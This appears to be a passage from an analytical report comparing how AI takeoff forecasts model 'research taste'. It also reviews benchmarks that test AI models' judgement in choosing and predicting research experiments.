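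Taste that is easy to verify may matter more for takeoff than it does in most sciences, because an experiment that tests a new training method usually produces a numerical result, such as the model's score or the compute it needed. It is therefore reasonable to assume that taste in choosing among these experiments improves steeply with effective compute. There is less reason to expect taste in choosing new lines of research to improve as steeply, because the benefit of a new line might not show up for a year.

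Another difficulty is that the model derives every skill from one measure of capability. Its 2026 version displays effective compute as points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do almost perfectly on some abstract reasoning puzzles and little better than chance on difficult science questions, while many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. No single scale can reproduce both patterns, so the paper uses four. An AI's position in the human range therefore depends on the skill, and an AI could pass the best researchers in knowledge of the literature long before it matched their judgement. This mainly affects the starting level of taste, but it also affects the slope if companies put more effort into some skills than others.

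The choice of human comparison group also changes the slope. The exams in Greenblatt's estimate compare AIs with everyone who takes them, but the AI Futures Model uses standard deviations among researchers at a leading AI company. Such companies select for ability, so their researchers probably differ less from one another than exam candidates do. If the spread among researchers were half as wide, a gain of one standard deviation among exam candidates would equal two among researchers, and the slope would double. A slope taken from exams could therefore be too low. Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes the two scales, but doubts that this matters much compared with his other sources of error.

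The most important uncertainty for takeoff is how much of the historical slope came from experience. Suppose that taste really depends on both effective compute and the number of experiments observed, N:

z = a × log E + b × log N + constant

When E and N grow together, a slope fitted to E alone includes the effect of both, and it predicts well as long as N keeps pace. Suppose that in a typical past year E grew 36-fold, N tripled, and each contributed half of the 2.1 standard deviations. Suppose also that during takeoff E grows 36-fold in a single month, while N, the number of experiments observed, rises by only 10%. The AI Futures Model would still add 2.1 standard deviations and multiply taste by 2.4. The formula with both terms would add 1.14 standard deviations and multiply taste by 1.6.

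## Forecasts that handle taste differently or leave it out

The AI Futures Model is unusual in giving research taste its own formula. Eight months earlier, two of its developers released a simpler forecast in which they estimated the effect of taste by hand at a few milestones. Growth models of takeoff mostly count better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, or treat research as a list of tasks that an AI either can or cannot do. None of the main alternatives has a variable for how many experiments an AI has observed.

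### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland published their forecast in April 2025 alongside the AI 2027 scenario, and the AI Futures Model superseded it that December. The April forecast starts with a superhuman coder, roughly equivalent to the Automated Coder, arriving in March 2027, and holds training compute fixed from then on. For each milestone, they estimated how many times faster software progress would be with AI than without it. They also estimated how long human researchers would need to go from each milestone to the next without AI help.

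| Gap | Human-only time (median) | Speedup at start and end | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

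The last column follows from the other two. If humans would need H years to cross a gap, and the speedup grows exponentially from m₁ to m₂ along the way, then:

calendar time = (H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

This gives 19/25 × 0.9/2.3, or 0.3 years, for the second gap. The median for the whole takeoff was about a year. A few professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected slower progress. Their median estimates were 0.55 years for the first gap and one year for the second.

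The speedup of 5 for the superhuman coder comes from better use of chips. With nearly instant coding, a company could give all its experiment compute to its most promising project for a while, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they ruin a run. The speedup of 25 for the Superhuman AI Researcher assumes thirty times as many workers, each thirty times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed, partly from informal polls, that a researcher with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of the normal pace. A researcher who thinks thirty times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, which by the same rule cuts the pace to 22%. The faster thinking therefore speeds up research only about 7 times, and they guessed that the extra workers would add a factor of 3. Bringing everyone up to the level of the best researcher adds a factor of 2.5, and the loss of diversity offsets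 part of this gain.

On these numbers, 900 times the labour makes research only about 21 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland conclude that limits on chips and running time would bring sharply diminishing returns unless AIs became better than people at selecting experiments. Their later speedups therefore depend on taste. The superintelligent AI researcher is two median-to-best steps above the top human. Their survey gives a factor of 3.25 for each step, so two steps multiply the speedup by about 10, from 25 to 250. They use the same reasoning to add a further factor of 8 for ASI. If the speedup had stayed at 25, the last two gaps would have taken 4.6 years instead of less than half a year.

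The human-only times are also guesses. For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered several reasons why an excellent coder might not be an excellent researcher, and guessed how long people would take to fix each one. They extrapolated the second gap from the first. They assumed that about 10 years of research, at the 2025 pace, would have produced an AI as good as the median researcher, and that 5 more would produce one as good as the best, so the total effort grows 1.5-fold in that step. They treated the second gap as a step twice as large, which requires 1.5² times the effort. The total therefore has to rise from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19. If the step from median to best had taken 10 years instead of 5, the second gap would have taken 60. For the last gap, their 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

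The forecast accounts for experience only through these guessed times. It suggests that the company could turn a coder into a researcher by training it to predict the results of experiments before they run, or to pick out the most promising breakthroughs of the six months after its training data ends. It adds that a scientist may have to learn from less data than an engineer does, which might require new training methods. Either could take years of human work, but the forecast divides those years by the speedup, which averages about 10 over the first gap. If one of the four years went into running experiments for an AI to learn from, the forecast would shorten that year to about five weeks, even though the company would have no extra chips to run the experiments on.

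### Better researchers counted as more researchers

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the point where AI has automated all AI research. They use the workforce from Forethought's interviews, thirty copies of each researcher thinking thirty times as fast, but hold computing power constant. With their median parameters, the model reduces to:

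growth rate of S ∝ L^0.3 / S^0.25, where L ∝ S

L is the AI labour doing research. S doubles when a software improvement is equivalent to doubling the number of AI copies, so its units differ from those of software efficiency in the AI Futures Model. The ratio of the two exponents, r, is 1.2. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each improvement then adds more labour than the next one requires. At 1.2 the acceleration is mild, and each doubling of S takes about 3% less time than the one before.

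Much of the speed therefore comes at the moment of automation, when software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The model also limits how far software can improve, and r falls as software approaches that limit. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress at least ten years into one. They put the chance of a takeoff faster than the AI 2027 median at very roughly 20%.

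This model represents better taste only as extra copies of an AI. Doubling the number of copies makes research 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. An AI with twice the taste would make research twice as fast, so it would count as ten copies of the old one, because 10^0.3 is about 2. The developers estimate that each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of copies, counting both better quality and lower running costs. They base this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7 doublings, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. They cite no measurements of how well AIs choose experiments.

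The acceleration depends on this conversion. Davidson and Houlden derive r from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of research input. They multiply this by 2 for the conversion into copies and by about 1.45 for improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce the result to 1.2 because compute is fixed and returns worsen as software nears its limits. Without the multiplication by 2, the same steps give about 0.6, and progress would slow down after the initial jump. An appendix estimates that r would be 1 to 2 if only efficiency gains counted, but the reductions for fixed compute and worsening returns, which it omits, would lower that range to about 0.3 to 0.6.

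Nothing in the model improves through experience. Holding experiment compute fixed lowers r because researchers find fewer improvements, but it doesn't affect how good the AIs' judgement is.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. That equivalence implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Few people who have supervised students would believe this.

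There may also be a limit to how many researchers can work usefully at once. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models miss this limit. In his model, effective research input is the scarcer of raw input and the "parallelization technology" that lets many researchers divide up the work and combine their results. Once a company reaches the limit, more copies of an AI researcher add nothing, so no number of them is worth as much as a doubling of taste. An explosion would still occur if the limit rose as fast as the supply of AI researchers. If the limit rose more slowly than that supply but faster than technology, the explosion would be slower. If it rose only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate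 indefinitely. Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied which case applies.

Trammell's model, as the Epoch AI report describes it, has no term for taste. He mentions research taste as a separate way automation could speed up progress, since each AI may become more intelligent much faster than people can. Learning appears only as part of coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can, among other things, learn from one another's results. He expects AIs to do this much better than people because they can share code and experiment logs without years of education.

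Trammell's other bottleneck, that some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, matters more for the experience-based rule. Extra chips can run more sequences of experiments side by side but can't shorten any of them. Adding copies therefore won't speed up the development of good judgement if it comes from following a line of work through many rounds, but will help if it comes from seeing a wide variety of results, because each copy can pass on what it finds.

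### Choosing experiments as one task among many

Task-automation models divide work into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as it improves. In the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson developed for a 2023 Open Philanthropy report, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of one able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. The model simulates how long companies would take to achieve that increase. The median time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the tasks and AI that could automate all of them is 2.9 years for the economy as a whole and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research.

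The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists the inputs to software research as capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and overall productivity, which follows a preset path. Choosing experiments is one of the tasks that AI eventually takes over. Software progress then supplies more AI labour for that task, but the model doesn't represent an AI whose choices make every experiment more valuable. It also leaves out data and training environments, so a shortage of experience can't slow progress in the model. Davidson nevertheless expects less than a year between AI that matches professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks and superintelligence, mainly because such AI would increase the amount of software research effort more than tenfold when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

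Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy, and its software efficiency depends on money:

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ / S^φ

I is investment in software research, and θ, λ and φ are constants. More capable AI speeds up software research only indirectly. It automates work, which makes the economy richer and lets it invest more in that research. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that this makes takeoff less aggressive than in Davidson's model, where better software speeds up research directly. They also consider GATE's default ceiling on software efficiency, 10,000 times today's level, far too low. The default in Davidson's model is a trillion.

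GATE also leaves out data. Its only learning is an optional feature in which investors revise their beliefs about how much compute automation will require. An economic feedback loop can still be powerful when combined with others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

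Tadepalli's own model comes closer to representing skill, because it separates AI's capability from its efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much work it gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. With compute and human labour fixed, an explosion requires both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Capability and efficiency each have a rate of return like Davidson and Houlden's r, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations.

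This prevents many weak AIs from replacing a stronger one on tasks that the weak AIs can't do at all. On any task they can do, more copies still make up for lower quality, so if choosing experiments counts as a task that AI can already do, the objection about Radford still applies to it. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that experiments need.

### A forecast without superhuman taste

A simplified version of the AI Futures Model shows what happens without a separate term for taste. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa reduces its 33 parameters to 8. His model treats early research taste as part of the planning that coding requires and ignores any taste beyond that. The main equation is:

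dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. This share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People work only on tasks that AI hasn't automated, so when AI has automated 99% of tasks, people can put a hundred times as much labour into each remaining task. The automated share never reaches 100%, so human labour is always a bottleneck.

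The median simulation passes 99% automation in late 2032. By 2035, most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times the research output and 1,000 to 10 million times the software efficiency. Kwa concludes that current trends would probably produce extremely powerful AI even without superhuman taste.

Most of that research output comes from chips. Near the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69, so a hundredfold increase in labour per task multiplies research output by only 2.6, while a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies it by 24. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. His results are therefore of little use for understanding a takeoff with a fixed supply of chips, the case that the AI 2027 forecast and Davidson and Houlden examine.

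In Kwa's model, a thousandfold increase in research output speeds up progress by far less than a thousandfold, because diminishing returns offset nearly all the extra research. Software efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year. Over nine years it increases 1,000 to 10 million times, which averages 2.2-fold to sixfold a year, close to the starting rate or below it.

The model's structure guarantees this kind of result because it has no term for taste. Software progress in the model can't keep accelerating exponentially or faster unless labour or compute does, so a taste-only singularity is impossible by assumption. Kwa therefore uses the model to forecast when AI will automate AI research, not the takeoff that follows. He notes that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste made research orders of magnitude more efficient.

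The forecasts differ in how they represent taste, but hardly any of them gives experience a role:

| Forecast | Treatment of taste | Route for experience |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Part of the assumed speedup at each milestone | Only through the guessed human-only times |
| Davidson and Houlden | Converted into an equivalent number of copies | None |
| Full Takeoff Model | One of the tasks that AI automates | None |
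| *GATE* | None; software progress depends on investment | None for AI researchers; investors can learn |
| Tadepalli | Part of the tasks that AI can do and its efficiency at them | None |
| METR | Early taste counted as part of coding; later taste ignored | None |
| Trammell | Mentioned as a separate channel, outside the model | Only as shared results, which help more AIs work in parallel |

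## What tests of AI research judgement show

By late 2026, researchers had tested AI's research judgement directly, so forecasters could use those results instead of trends borrowed from other skills. AI beat human experts in some of these tests and did little better than guessing in others, partly because the tests define good judgement differently. Some measure agreement with experienced researchers, some measure how well AI predicts what journals and later readers will value, and some compare its judgements with experimental results.

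### Agreement with experienced researchers

In Anthropic's *TASTE* benchmark, the right answer is the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Two proposals could enter the benchmark as a pair only if the same researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

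Before the discussion and filtering, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The 77% estimate of expert accuracy on the final pairs is indirect. It combines scores from different people, because often no second researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where a direct check was possible, agreement was 83%, according to the summary of *TASTE*.

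Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so even 60% is only just above chance, and no other frontier model clearly beat guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies it got only about four of the other 18 right. On those 18, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the prompt more closely, despite instructions not to. Hiding the prompt raised their accuracy by 17 points. Part of the gap between models and experts therefore comes from this tendency, which developers may be able to fix without improving the models' understanding of research.

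The main weakness of *TASTE* is that nobody ran the proposals. A model is marked against the judgement of ten researchers, so one with better judgement would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

The same problem affects tests of how models choose a research direction. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave eight models the context of an existing study and several directions for continuing it. The models often rejected the direction the study's authors had recommended, and many kept their choice when the options appeared in a different order. Their disagreement with the authors was therefore more than noise, but it doesn't show who was right.

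### Citations, journals and later research

Citations reflect the judgement of a whole field rather than a few people. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict, from titles and abstracts, which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations. An answer counted only if the model gave it with the papers shown in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. Training on citation records raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training records ended. Training still helped when both papers had links to the same faculty member, so the model wasn't just learning to recognise famous names.

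The test has no human baseline, and it is easier than choosing what to work on, because an abstract usually describes the results. Tong and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas that their citation predictor would score highly. Three other language models rated its ideas above the untrained version's about 80% of the time, but nobody carried the ideas out.

Citation prediction becomes much harder when the results are missing and the papers are similar. In a small informal test from late 2025, models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 read summaries of 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, which described each paper's approach but not its results. All the models did badly at ranking the papers by how quickly their citations had grown. With so few papers on one narrow topic, the ranking may have depended heavily on luck.

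In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) turned recent articles from eight fields, including management and economics, into short research pitches without their methods or results. The task was to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each article. In management, they also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who were right 36.2% of the time individually and 41.6% by majority vote. Guessing would give 25%. Eleven frontier models averaged 31.1%, and six of them never put a pitch in the lowest tier. After training on 4,479 earlier pitches and their tiers, four models scored between 55.0% and 59.2%. Across the eight fields, the best trained model's score ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

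A journal's decision also depends on the methods and results, which neither the people nor the models could see. It depends on fashion too, and a model can learn what editors in a field like without learning which ideas are true or useful.

Proposing good ideas may be harder than recognising them. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rates proposals by how closely they resemble what the research community did next. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, and the benchmark compared these with papers from 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level in matching the literature that researchers cited and 18% in matching their ideas. They often found the right topics and methods but rarely the concrete plans. This measure penalises originality, since an AI with better ideas than the whole field would score badly.

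### Decisions during a project

Research also involves many smaller decisions, such as what to try after a confusing result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test based on real work sessions between January and March. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a detour. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%.

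Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these figures don't show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of comparisons when the researcher's move was weak and 20% when it was strong, it would win more than half overall only if over two-thirds of the researchers' moves were weak. The judge was also a Claude model, and may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments.

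Individually good decisions must also combine into a good project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

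The agents handled the engineering well, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too soon and settled for weaker ones. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

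Two projects are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Even so, Kirgis and colleagues found a kind of failure that a choice between two proposals can't reveal, because the agents had more trouble testing a hypothesis fairly than finding a good one.

### Results of experiments

The research skill most relevant to takeoff is predicting which experiments will succeed. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested this with pairs of ideas that researchers had already compared on the same benchmarks. Frontier models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the better idea no more often than chance, even with a tool for finding relevant papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used results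 from public leaderboards to train models with only 8 billion parameters to make such predictions.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicting which solutions will work makes research more productive. Their agent could propose far more solutions than it could run, so they added a language model to choose among the candidates. When the model could read the candidates' plans and code and the solutions already run, the agent's average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks rose from 0.684, without the model, to 0.711. When the model could also run small pilot experiments, the score was 0.729. These gains are modest, and they don't show how a human researcher would have chosen.

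Most agents run only the experiments they choose, so nobody learns whether the rejected ones would have been better. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem by having a separate agent attempt every proposed experiment. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed sets of five small experiments, ranked them, and forecast whether each result would pass a preset threshold. Three AI auditors then rated the value of the completed experiments.

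The models' first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment that the model had written down first matched the auditors' favourite about as often. The models' forecasts were better than a base rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five descriptions. Designing the experiments therefore gave the models no detectable advantage in predicting the results.

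All the ratings in *rTaste* come from AI models, and there is no human baseline. The models also had information that every experiment would run, which may have reduced their incentive to rank carefully. Models do much better when they can run a series of experiments towards a measurable goal. Jaffe and Sherburn found that, on such tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same score.

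### Why the results disagree

The table compares four of the tests that measure how often a model or a person makes the right choice.

| Test | What decides the right answer | Random guessing | Human researchers | AI without special training | AI trained on past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TASTE* | Preferences of experienced researchers | 50% | 77% | 60% (best) | – |
| Tong and colleagues | Later citations | 25% | – | 81.6% (best) | 82.7% |
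| Gong and colleagues, management only | Tier of the journal | 25% | 36.2% (average individual) | 38.8% (best) | 59.2% |
| Kanke | AI auditors' ratings after the experiments | 20% | – | 38% (average) | – |

A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A paper that introduces a popular dataset may attract thousands of citations without making anyone's training run cheaper, while a training method that an AI company keeps secret may save it a great deal of compute and never be cited. Gong and colleagues object that citations build up over years and depend on where a paper appears and whom its authors know. Journal decisions come sooner but are no better a measure of an experiment's value.

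Expert opinion can differ from experimental results too. Kanke cites earlier work in which expert researchers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. When researchers carried out ideas from that work, the AI-generated ones lost their advantage. Forecasters who used the original ratings to measure AI's research taste would have overestimated it.

The tests also provide different amounts of information. The abstracts used by Tong and colleagues often show how a study turned out, while the pitches used by Gong and colleagues contain only a question and some theory. This may explain much of why frontier models score 80% on citations but near chance on journal tiers. The candidates differ too. *TASTE* keeps only pairs of proposals to which one researcher gave very different scores, which makes the choice easier, but one model wrote all of the proposals, which may make them more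 alike than proposals from different people.

None of these scores therefore measures research taste as a whole. Takeoff forecasts depend on the value gained per experiment, so tests that run the experiments deserve the most weight. But these tests don't measure taste in choosing a field or a long-term direction, which expert opinion may capture better.

### Improvement across releases and within one system

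Newer models do better than older ones on several of these tests. In five months, the share of comparisons with researchers' weak moves that Anthropic's best model won rose from 51% to 64%. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the compute advantage of frontier models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. *TASTE* shows no clear trend. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on it, though they were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. If research taste simply followed general capability, they would probably have done better, but the evidence is weak because the test has only 92 pairs.

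A rising score across model releases could come from more training compute or from more records of past research, because the two have grown together. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. It also allows that more compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. To find out whether either input improves judgement, researchers need to change one at a time.

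Tong and colleagues came close to doing this when they trained five Qwen2.5 models to predict citations. Accuracy rose with size, from 61.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 81.5% at 32 billion. This fits the compute-based rule, since larger models take more compute to train. But a model of fixed size also became steadily more accurate as it trained on more pairs, which supports the experience-based rule. For this kind of judgement, both a model's general capability and the number of outcomes in its training data seem to matter.

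The results from management are stronger evidence that experience matters. Without training on past decisions, even frontier models did little better than chance. After training, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored slightly higher than the larger GPT-4.1. Qwen3-30B scored 58.3% on articles from after June 2025 when trained on recent records, but 46.7% when trained on records from 2015 to 2020. The older set was about a quarter smaller, which may account for some of the difference.

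Experience seems to have helped people less than training helped the models. Gong and colleagues also tested 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and their majority vote was as accurate as that of an equally sized panel of editors. Neither career stage nor familiarity with the topic predicted who judged well. One possible reason is that editors rarely get clear feedback on their decisions, while the trained models saw thousands of pitches with the answers attached.

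In these studies, the models learned from the outcomes of other people's work. Once an automated researcher had learned all it could from those outcomes, it would have to learn from its own experiments. Studies of whether AI can do this are recent and small.

*EdgeBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. The agent did better when it worked continuously, with its files and feedback intact, than when it made six separate two-hour attempts from scratch and kept the best. The improvement therefore didn't come only from having more tries. However, a continuous run also keeps the partly finished solution, and improving something that works is easier than starting again. A comparison in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) is designed to separate this advantage from the benefit of learning. It keeps the solution but erases the agent's context, its notes and the comments in its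 code. If the agent then does worse than one that kept them, the difference must come from what it had learned.

Takeoff requires AI systems to apply their experience to new problems. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested this with five frontier agents on nine families of related tasks. Agents that kept their code, hypotheses and procedures from earlier tasks found better solutions sooner, on average, for the same budget. But only Sonnet 4.6 kept a substantial advantage after controlling for the number of candidate solutions and the time to the first one. The agents sometimes stuck to old ideas, searched poorly after a good start or submitted the wrong solution at the end.

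The difference between a better start and better later choices matters for the forecasts. An agent that reuses last month's code saves time at the start of a project, but its taste has improved only if each later experiment also yields more. By that stricter standard, one of five agents showed a clear benefit from experience.

Better ways of storing experience may improve an agent's research judgement. *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (2026) describes a method that condenses records of earlier experiments into a library, which an agent consults when deciding what to run. If the library holds nothing relevant, the agent runs a small pilot experiment first. The method improved performance on research benchmarks, but some of the gain may come from the pilots rather than the library. A pilot can show whether one idea is promising without making the agent a better judge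 of the next.

Showing a model more examples is less reliable. *TASTE* reports that some models improved when given examples of researchers' past preferences, while others did not. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a researcher tended to like. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents received repeated rounds of criticism but did not change course.

These experiments provide some evidence that a system can improve through its own experience while its underlying model stays the same. But they lasted only hours or days and mostly measured the quality of solutions. They don't show how much taste would improve in a company's automated researchers, which would work for months and could retrain on their own results.

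### From a benchmark score to value per experiment

To use a benchmark in the AI Futures Model, forecasters would have to convert its scores into the value gained per experiment. For a test that compares pairs, the conversion depends on how much the candidate experiments differ in value and how many there are to choose from.

Suppose that the logarithms of a researcher's estimates and of the true values both follow normal distributions, with correlation r. The chance of ranking a random pair correctly is then:

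accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, and 77% to 0.75. The table assumes that each researcher picks the candidate they think is best out of ten, as in the earlier example from Lifland's simulation. It shows the typical value of that choice relative to a random draw.

| Log standard deviation of candidates' values | 60% accuracy | 77% accuracy | Advantage of the more accurate researcher |
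|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 times |
| 2 | 2.6 | 10 | 3.9 times |

The same gap in accuracy could mean an advantage of 40% or nearly fourfold, depending on how much the candidates vary. *TASTE* doesn't measure that variation, and it uses pairs picked for their clear differences rather than random ones. Its labels are also opinions about proposals, not measured values. Its scores therefore can't yet give even a rough figure for value per experiment.

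Forecasters also need to convert measured test results into compute. Foster and colleagues raised their agent's score from 0.684 to 0.729, but a forecast depends on how much more compute the original agent would have needed to reach 0.729. That could be several times as much if its score had almost stopped rising, or only a few extra hours' worth if the score was still climbing quickly.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure compute directly, so their results are closest to what forecasters need. But using their trend in a forecast means assuming that the aspects of taste they don't test improve just as fast.

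The AI Futures Model also needs an estimate of how much human researchers differ. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, about three per task, and used the best attempt as their baseline. Three experts per task are enough to compare an AI with a good researcher, but far too few to show how much better a top researcher is than a median one. If several dozen researchers attempted the same tasks, forecasters could estimate the top-to-median multiplier from results instead of opinions.

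## Taste as a stock built by experiments and worn down by a moving frontier

The experience-based rule comes from Oliver Sourbut, who wrote *You can't skip exploration*. In comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Model, he objects that the model treats taste as a general ability and ignores how researchers acquire it. He describes taste as a learned sense of which experiments will be informative, and compares it to a stock of capital that needs steady investment because it wears out.

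### Learning which experiments are informative

An experiment is informative if its result could change what a researcher believes or does next. A researcher who has seen fifty changes to a training method work in small models and fail in large ones will skip the fifty-first, or test it only at the size where such changes usually fail. A newcomer who is just as clever may use a week of computing time learning what the first researcher already knew.

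Taste in this sense includes coming up with experiments as well as judging them. Sourbut compares the two to the skills of a chef, who invents recipes, and a food critic, who can tell which are good. Most tests of AI's research judgement resemble the critic's job, because the model chooses between proposals that somebody else wrote.

Some research taste carries over between fields. Careful planning and an open mind help everywhere, and some people learn faster than others in any subject. Sourbut argues that the rest is specific to a field. Nobody is born with a feel for which tests of a new material will reveal the most, and experts who change fields usually contribute only once they know the new one fairly well.

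Sourbut bases this argument on general observation and offers no measurements. The study in which models and editors predicted journal tiers gives the argument mixed support. Training on past decisions improved the models a lot, but experienced editors as a group did no better than doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

Even if taste is specific to a field, this may not slow an AI takeoff. In the online discussion of Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Sourbut wrote that nobody gets better at chemistry just by playing around with GPUs. Another participant replied that an intelligence explosion needs only experience of AI research. Whether the resulting AI would be good at chemistry is a separate question, and this participant expected it to catch up with human chemists quickly.

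The reply succeeds against the chemistry example because AI research takes place on computers, so automated researchers would produce the experience they need as they worked. But the reply doesn't show that they would produce enough. Sourbut answered that only experience of experiments at the frontier, direct or second-hand, keeps taste up to date, and the frontier of AI research moves unusually fast.

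### How taste goes out of date

Taste can decline because researchers forget what they knew, lose skill or leave. AI systems can avoid most of these losses by keeping records. Taste also declines when old lessons stop applying, which matters more for takeoff and happens even to a researcher with a perfect memory.

Sourbut gives the growth of models and datasets as the clearest example. A researcher who had learned from models the size of GPT-1 might have dismissed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works well on GPT-3 but may have done nothing for models that small. The researcher would have remembered the old results correctly but been wrong to apply them to larger models. If a field changes enough, its researchers have to go back to trial and error.

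How quickly taste becomes outdated depends on how far it generalises. If lessons from one generation of models hold for the next five, taste becomes outdated slowly even when progress is fast. Sourbut considers the degree of generalisation one of the most important unknowns but doesn't estimate it.

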